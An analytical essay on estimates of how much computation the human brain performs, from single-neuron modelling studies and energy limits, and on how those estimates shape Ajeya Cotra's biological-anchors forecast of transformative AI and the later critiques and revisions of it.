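The most concrete evidence for a high figure comes from David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London's *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (preprint 2019, published 2021). They took a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from the rat cortex, sent random spikes to its synapses, and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the voltage of the surrounding membrane, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

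Carlsmith worked out what the seven-layer network costs for each millisecond of activity, counting pairs of one multiplication and one addition:

First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time-steps × 128 channels = 5.7 million

Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million

That rounds to 10 million pairs per millisecond, or 2e10 FLOP/s for one cell. Multiplying by 1e11 neurons gives 2e21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

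Beniaguev and his colleagues described the size of their network as an upper bound, since a smaller one might do the same job. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the network's performance nearly levels off at four layers. Cutting the network from seven layers to four would save only about a fifth of the computation, though, because the first layer accounts for most of it.

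The network also had the unusually demanding target of matching spikes to the millisecond. As *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains, earlier studies had matched a neuron's firing rate averaged over time, which two layers could do. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain relies on millisecond timing. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts, though not all. He mentions a simulation in which changing one spike among millions completely reorganized the simulated network's activity within half a second. Real brains tolerate noise that shifts the timing of spikes, so they plausibly don't depend on each spike being exactly right.

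Later work showed that much smaller models can meet the same target. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues fitted the same simulated cell with a model whose internal variables each fade at their own rate. One version first adds up the inputs on each branch, then combines these sums with a small network.

The table below gives each model's score for predicting spikes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Beniaguev and colleagues had proposed 0.991 as good enough. The last column roughly converts parameter counts to compute, assuming two FLOPs per parameter every millisecond.

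| Model | Parameters | Score | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 2e21 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 | above 0.991 | 1e19 |
| Version with branches | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 2e18 |
| Smaller version with branches | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1e18 |
| Integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 3e17 |

A better choice of model therefore lowered the estimate about a thousandfold. The totals are still above 1e17, partly because they include computation for every input at every time-step. This way of counting puts even the integrate-and-fire neuron above Carlsmith's range. By the same count, the versions with branches need only four to six times as much computation as the simplest model, which is within the 11-fold cap from the tree-structure argument.

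The result doesn't support integrate-and-fire neurons, which fitted the cell poorly, perhaps partly because the fitted versions never reached their spiking threshold. Spieler and colleagues needed between 10 and 20 internal variables for accurate predictions, and performance fell significantly when they simplified how the model combined its inputs. The versions with branches also needed information about which synapses were neighbors on the cell's branches. Like the earlier studies of dendrites, this one tested its models against a simulation, not a living cell.

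Human neurons seem harder to imitate than rat neurons. In *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data release for their 2026 paper, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues trained a three-layer network on each of 24 simulated cells, 12 from rats and 12 from humans. They converted the remaining errors into an index from 0 (a score of 0.999) to 1 (a score of 0.9). The index was between 0.19 and 0.25 for the rat cells and between 0.31 and 0.43 for the human cells. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a preprint of the same work, attributes the difference mainly to the area and branching of human dendrites and to their NMDA receptors.

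This index can't be converted into FLOP/s, because it measures how well a network of fixed size performs, not how large a network each cell needs. Even the hardest human cell scored about 0.993. That isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.991, since the tests differed and these cells had simplified dendrites, but it gives no sign that human neurons need vastly larger networks. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, reports that one type of simulated human neuron could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. If each spike corresponds to one subunit requiring 11 FLOPs per millisecond, the dendrites of the whole brain would need about 3e16 FLOP/s.

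Even if predicting a neuron took a huge network, that wouldn't show that the neuron can do what the network can do. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and his colleagues suggested a direct test: teaching a single pyramidal neuron a task such as classifying handwritten digits. Carlsmith agrees that success would be very strong evidence. Paul Christiano was very skeptical that a neuron could do it.

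Researchers have since begun to study what tasks a neuron can perform, as well as what models can predict its behavior. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) describes pyramidal neurons as "general-purpose analog computational units" and reports that harder tasks draw on non-linear processes across the dendrites, and that removing those processes markedly impaired performance. Its predictions for living brains still need testing. Spieler and colleagues report a similar result, in which single units of their model solved difficult tasks, such as tracing a path through an image of more than 16,000 pixels. They urge caution because those units were several times larger than the ones that matched the cell, and the training method was not biologically plausible.

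### The energy ceiling

In 2015, Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, estimated about 1e21 FLOP/s by counting possible computations in dendrites and other parts of the neuron. Carlsmith lists two more estimates of 1e21, one based on interactions between proteins and the other on activity in microtubules, the tiny tubes that help give a cell its shape. The agreement is mostly a coincidence, since the estimates are based on counts of different things. None of them shows that the brain needs all of the counted activity to perform its tasks.

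The brain's energy use gives a reason to doubt figures this high. It limits the brain to 7e21 bit erasures a second because, by Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3e-21 joules. An ordinary addition of two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits into at most 9, so it erases at least 7. If the brain's useful operations resemble such additions, it can do at most about 1e21 of them a second.

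The brain would have to run close to the physical limit to reach that number, and it probably runs far from that limit. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate by Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and cells use 1e5 to 1e8 times the minimum energy. If the same were true of all the brain's processing, the brain would handle only about 7e13 to 7e16 bits a second.

Larson, however, isn't persuaded by this upper limit, because the brain might compute in ways that don't erase bits. Cao's point about chemistry suggests a similar gap. If a useful physical process in a cell would take a computer thousands of FLOPs to reproduce, the number of bit erasures doesn't limit the number of FLOPs needed. Carlsmith concedes that the method has gaps but still thinks the brain's tasks are unlikely to require more FLOPs than the limit.

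### Who has to prove what

Carlsmith thinks experts' default assumptions play a central role in how they approach the question, and these defaults matter because there is so little decisive evidence. Markus Meister's default is the simplest model, while Larson's is all the information processing in cell biology. Carlsmith distinguishes how neuroscientists should do their research from how someone should bet now on what they will eventually find.

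De Schutter calls it "a dangerous game" to simplify a mechanism before understanding it. That is sensible advice for neuroscientists, who could discard what they need to explain. But a forecaster has to estimate how likely each possibility is, and "we cannot rule out 1e21" is consistent with a probability of 2% or 60%.

Assuming the worst case also has no natural stopping point. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates rise from 1e25 FLOP/s for the brain's metabolism to 1e43 for the random behavior of its individual molecules. If the best guess had to cover every possibility that hasn't been disproved, it would rise with every more detailed simulation anyone could imagine. Larson thinks the evidence is insufficient to justify any conclusion, which undercuts a high estimate as much as a low one.

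His worst-case default makes more sense for someone who wants to be nearly certain that a computer is big enough. That person should leave a wide margin, so the safe figure can be much higher than the most likely one. By the same reasoning, the lack of proof that simple neuron models are inadequate in the deeper parts of the brain is weak support for a low estimate, because nobody has yet been able to run the experiments that could provide that proof.

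## What the disagreement does to the biological anchors forecasts

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) uses Carlsmith's estimate to forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, a research group, says the framework treats compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress. Cotra asked how much computation training a transformative model would take with the methods of 2020, and when someone could afford it. The experts' disagreement affects only the answer to the first question.

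### From a brain to a date

Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 1e15 FLOP/s, with a wide distribution around it. She assumes that AI designs are less efficient than brains, so she estimates that a transformative model would run at about 1e16 FLOP/s. The adjustment relies partly on comparisons between natural and human-made things, such as leaves and solar panels. In an objection that appears in Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later, however good machine learning was at the time.

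The next step is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Cotra assumes about 30 FLOP/s per parameter, based on existing neural networks and on how often a model working at human speed would need to run. That gives about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Training then takes:

Training FLOP = model FLOP/s × seconds per example × number of examples

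The number of examples grows as the number of parameters raised to a power of about 0.8. Cotra calls the seconds per example the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell how well it did. This might be seconds for a reply to a customer or years for learning a new profession. Cotra considers short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, about 9 hours and about a year. At 32 seconds, each example takes 3e17 FLOP, so her short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP corresponds to about 3e13 examples.

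Three other anchors skip some of these steps. The genome anchor keeps the model's FLOP/s but assumes only about 7.5e8 parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's FLOP/s by the time a human takes to grow up. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons.

| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Median training FLOP | If the brain figure were 100 times higher |
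|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 1e31 | about 4,000 times more |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3e34 | about 4,000 times more |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 1e38 | about 4,000 times more |
| Genome | 10% | 3e33 | 100 times more |
| Lifetime | 5% | 1e28 | 100 times more |
| Evolution | 10% | 1e41 | no direct change |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that training would take more computation than any of the anchors predicts.

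The evolution anchor depends on the same kind of judgment about neurons, though it doesn't use the human figure. Cotra treats the average ancestor as a tiny worm that performs 10,000 FLOP/s. Using Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would raise that to 4e8 FLOP/s per worm, and the anchor would rise 40,000-fold.

Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains how Cotra gets from these totals to a date. In 2020, one dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of a country's GDP. She forecast a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

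Alexander writes that Carlsmith arrived at 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s partly because most experts gave that number. This makes the experts sound more united than they were, since several declined to give any number.

### What a higher brain estimate would change

Cotra's lifetime calculation assumes that a person takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. With three different figures for the brain, it gives:

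1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

1e17 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e26 FLOP

1e21 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e30 FLOP

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the computation available for a training run has grown 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, it takes 3.6 years to close a hundredfold gap and 10.8 years to close a millionfold one. Starting from GPT-3, the same growth would have taken the largest runs past 1e24 FLOP in 2022 and 1e26 around the end of 2025, and would take them to 1e30 in about 2033. So AI companies can probably already afford a training run as large as the lifetime total implied by even the top of Carlsmith's range.

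A human lifetime's worth of computation may be far too little to train an AI. Cotra points out that AI systems need much more experience than people do. She estimates that GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. She also thought that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have paid for it. She therefore set her median at 1,000 times the lifetime figure, then raised it to 1e28 after ruling out amounts that companies had already tried.

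The neural-network anchors change more than the lifetime anchor because the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s enters their calculation twice. A model with 100 times the FLOP/s takes 100 times as much computation on each example. It also has 100 times as many parameters, so it needs about 40 times as many examples (100 to the power of 0.8), which brings the total to about 4,000 times as much training computation. Cotra gives these anchors 65% of the total weight.

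The next table converts these increases into years of delay. Under Cotra's assumptions, the amount of training computation developers can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 2.5-fold a year while spending is doubling and about 1.8-fold a year once spending can grow only as fast as the economy. The last column instead uses Epoch AI's estimate that computation and algorithms together have actually improved 10.7-fold a year.

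| Change in the brain estimate | Anchors affected | Delay at Cotra's rates | Delay at 3.6-fold (computation alone) | Delay at 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e15 to 1e17 | Lifetime, genome | 5 to 8 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | Neural network | 9 to 14 years | 6 years | 3 to 4 years |
| 1e15 to 1e21 | Lifetime, genome | 15 to 24 years | 11 years | 6 years |
| 1e15 to 1e21 | Neural network | 28 to 43 years | 19 years | 10 to 11 years |

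Alexander found that the forecast barely changes when only the medium-horizon anchor is kept, so the neural-network rows are a fair guide to the whole forecast. At Cotra's rates, a brain estimate of 1e17 would have moved her median from 2052 into the 2060s, and an estimate of 1e13 would have moved it to around 2040. The range from 1e13 to 1e17 corresponds to about seven orders of magnitude of training computation. That is as wide as the gap between her short-horizon and long-horizon medians, and she called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

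The disagreement among neuroscientists matters less when progress is faster, because each order of magnitude takes less time to cross. Someone who thinks the brain needs 1e17 FLOP/s would have expected AI about a decade later than Cotra did in 2020. At the growth rates Epoch AI measured, the same belief would delay the forecast by only three or four years.

### Critics who think neurons are more complex

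In 2021, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the study by Beniaguev and colleagues might push biological-anchor forecasts later. The author reasoned that if imitating one biological neuron takes about 1,000 artificial ones, forecasters might be underestimating the brain's computational power by up to a factor of 1,000. The author later added that Cotra's report already assumes biological neurons are more powerful than artificial ones, and that the apparent complexity of biological neurons might not be useful.

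Replies to the post raised two further problems. The study did not test how many biological neurons it would take to imitate an artificial one, and that number might also be large. Also, imitating a large network need not take as much computation per neuron as imitating a single neuron, since a model of many neurons together might be able to skip most of the detail.

One reply gave an estimate of 1e17 FLOP/s for using the study's network for every neuron, which is within the range Cotra already allowed for. But the calculation multiplies 1e8 FLOP/s per neuron by 1e11 neurons, which gives 1e19, not 1e17. The assumed FLOP/s per neuron was also too low, since Carlsmith's count for the same network comes to 2e21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. So the study's network can't be dismissed as already within Cotra's range. The better reply is that much smaller models later performed as well, and that imitating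 a neuron may be much harder than performing its function.

Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer argued in a 2023 essay that transformative AI by 2043 is less than 1% likely. One of their conditions is that AI must become cheap enough to run in place of human workers. A higher estimate of the brain's FLOP/s makes this condition harder to meet, but it raises running costs only in proportion, while training costs rise by a larger factor. At 2020 prices, the V100 processors needed for 1e15 FLOP/s cost about $100,000, those for 1e17 cost $10 million and those for 1e21 cost $100 billion. If the highest estimates were right and AI needed to match the brain's computation, human-level AI would remain too expensive to compete with human workers for a long time.

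Carlsmith's conversation notes have played little visible part in this debate. The forum discussion relied on the single-neuron study and Carlsmith's report, and Alexander's 2022 assessment doesn't cite the notes either. Some of the notes would have given the critics a more relevant argument than the one they used. For example, Konrad Kording's high estimate of 1e20 FLOP/s is based on the idea that a neuron adjusts its ion channels as it learns. If he is right, the extra complexity helps the brain do its work, whereas a network that imitates a neuron might reproduce detail that the brain doesn't use.

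### Whether the brain says anything about timing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. If he is right, it hardly matters which neuroscientist's estimate is best. As Alexander recounts, Yudkowsky began with a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 put the brain at about 1e13 FLOP/s and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Computers reached Moravec's target in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

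Under Cotra's framework, Moravec's mistake in this example was leaving out training. Yudkowsky thought the mistake was more basic. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people know too little about either to infer how much computation AI needs from how much the brain uses.

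He also doubted that steady improvement in algorithms could replace new ideas. If algorithms had become only about 50 times more efficient since 2006, he argued, researchers should be able to reproduce the AI of 2021 with 2006 methods and 50 times the computing power, which he thought they plainly couldn't do. He expected new methods to bring AI sooner than Cotra forecast, although Alexander notes that a new method could also need more computation.

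Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take an analysis based on watts seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and begun to succeed at vision and speech as its power use approached the brain's. He thought AI's progress had followed this pattern with computation. He accepted that new approaches might appear but would not bet on one dominating by 2040, since deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade.

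Karnofsky makes a more modest case for the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but he values the anchors for setting rough limits on when AI might arrive, which doesn't require a precise brain estimate. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued similarly that if researchers soon find the best algorithm for whatever computing power they have, they should match the brain by the time they have as much computing power as the brain, and sooner if the brain's algorithm is inefficient.

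Alexander took a position between the two. Yudkowsky's objections mostly persuaded him to be less certain. But he was impressed by the observation that human technology usually falls within a few orders of magnitude of nature's, and by the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that new methods tend to appear once there is enough computation to develop them. He changed his expectations very little, because Cotra's date was close to what he already believed.

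AI progress since then has supported Karnofsky on one point. Alexander wrote in his retrospective that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky described had appeared by early 2026, and that performance had mostly kept improving predictably with computation. But Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would come well before 2050 has held up better than Cotra's median. Neither result tests the brain estimate, since AI can improve steadily with computation whether the brain performs 1e13 or 1e21 FLOP/s.

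### What made the forecast too late

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median around 2040. Her main reasons for shortening her timelines were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, more confidence that short-horizon training could work, and surprisingly fast progress. She did not list a new estimate of the brain's computation among them.

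Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) went further and named 2025 to 2040 as the most likely period. He expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had, and criticized her for treating its rate as a single number instead of a range.

Alexander's retrospective also attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra and the researcher Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023, were close on spending and the price of computation. But they assumed that algorithms would improve by only about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI estimated a threefold improvement. They also ignored that training runs were getting longer. They expected a 3.6-fold improvement each year from all sources combined, about as much as the growth in computation alone produced.

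Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it would be harder to optimize for directly. According to Alexander, later research showed that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more of the easy gains remain.

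In 2025, John Crox tested the effect of these errors by putting Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, which moved the predicted date from 2043 to 2030. A rough version of the same test on Cotra's numbers keeps her brain estimate and changes only the rate of progress. Her medium-horizon anchor requires 3e34 FLOP, 3e11 times what GPT-3 used. Growth of 10.7-fold a year from 2020 would close that gap in about 11 years, around 2031.

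Changing the brain estimate as well has a smaller effect. At the same growth rate, 1e13 FLOP/s would give a date around 2028, and 1e17 would give 2035. Only extreme estimates make a larger difference; 1e21 would give a date of about 2042. All these dates assume that growth continues at its recent pace, which requires companies to keep spending much more each year.

These tests compare Cotra's forecast with newer forecasts because transformative AI, by her definition, has not yet arrived. They show that other factors can explain why her date now looks late without any error in the brain estimate, but they can't confirm that the estimate was right. It could be too low by a factor of 100, and the only sign would be that transformative AI arrives a few years later than the corrected model predicts.

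Some newer forecasts use direct measurements of AI's abilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its model on the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation organization METR. The group uses these measurements to estimate the effective computation needed to build an "automated coder," an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for such a system from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of results from newly tested models.
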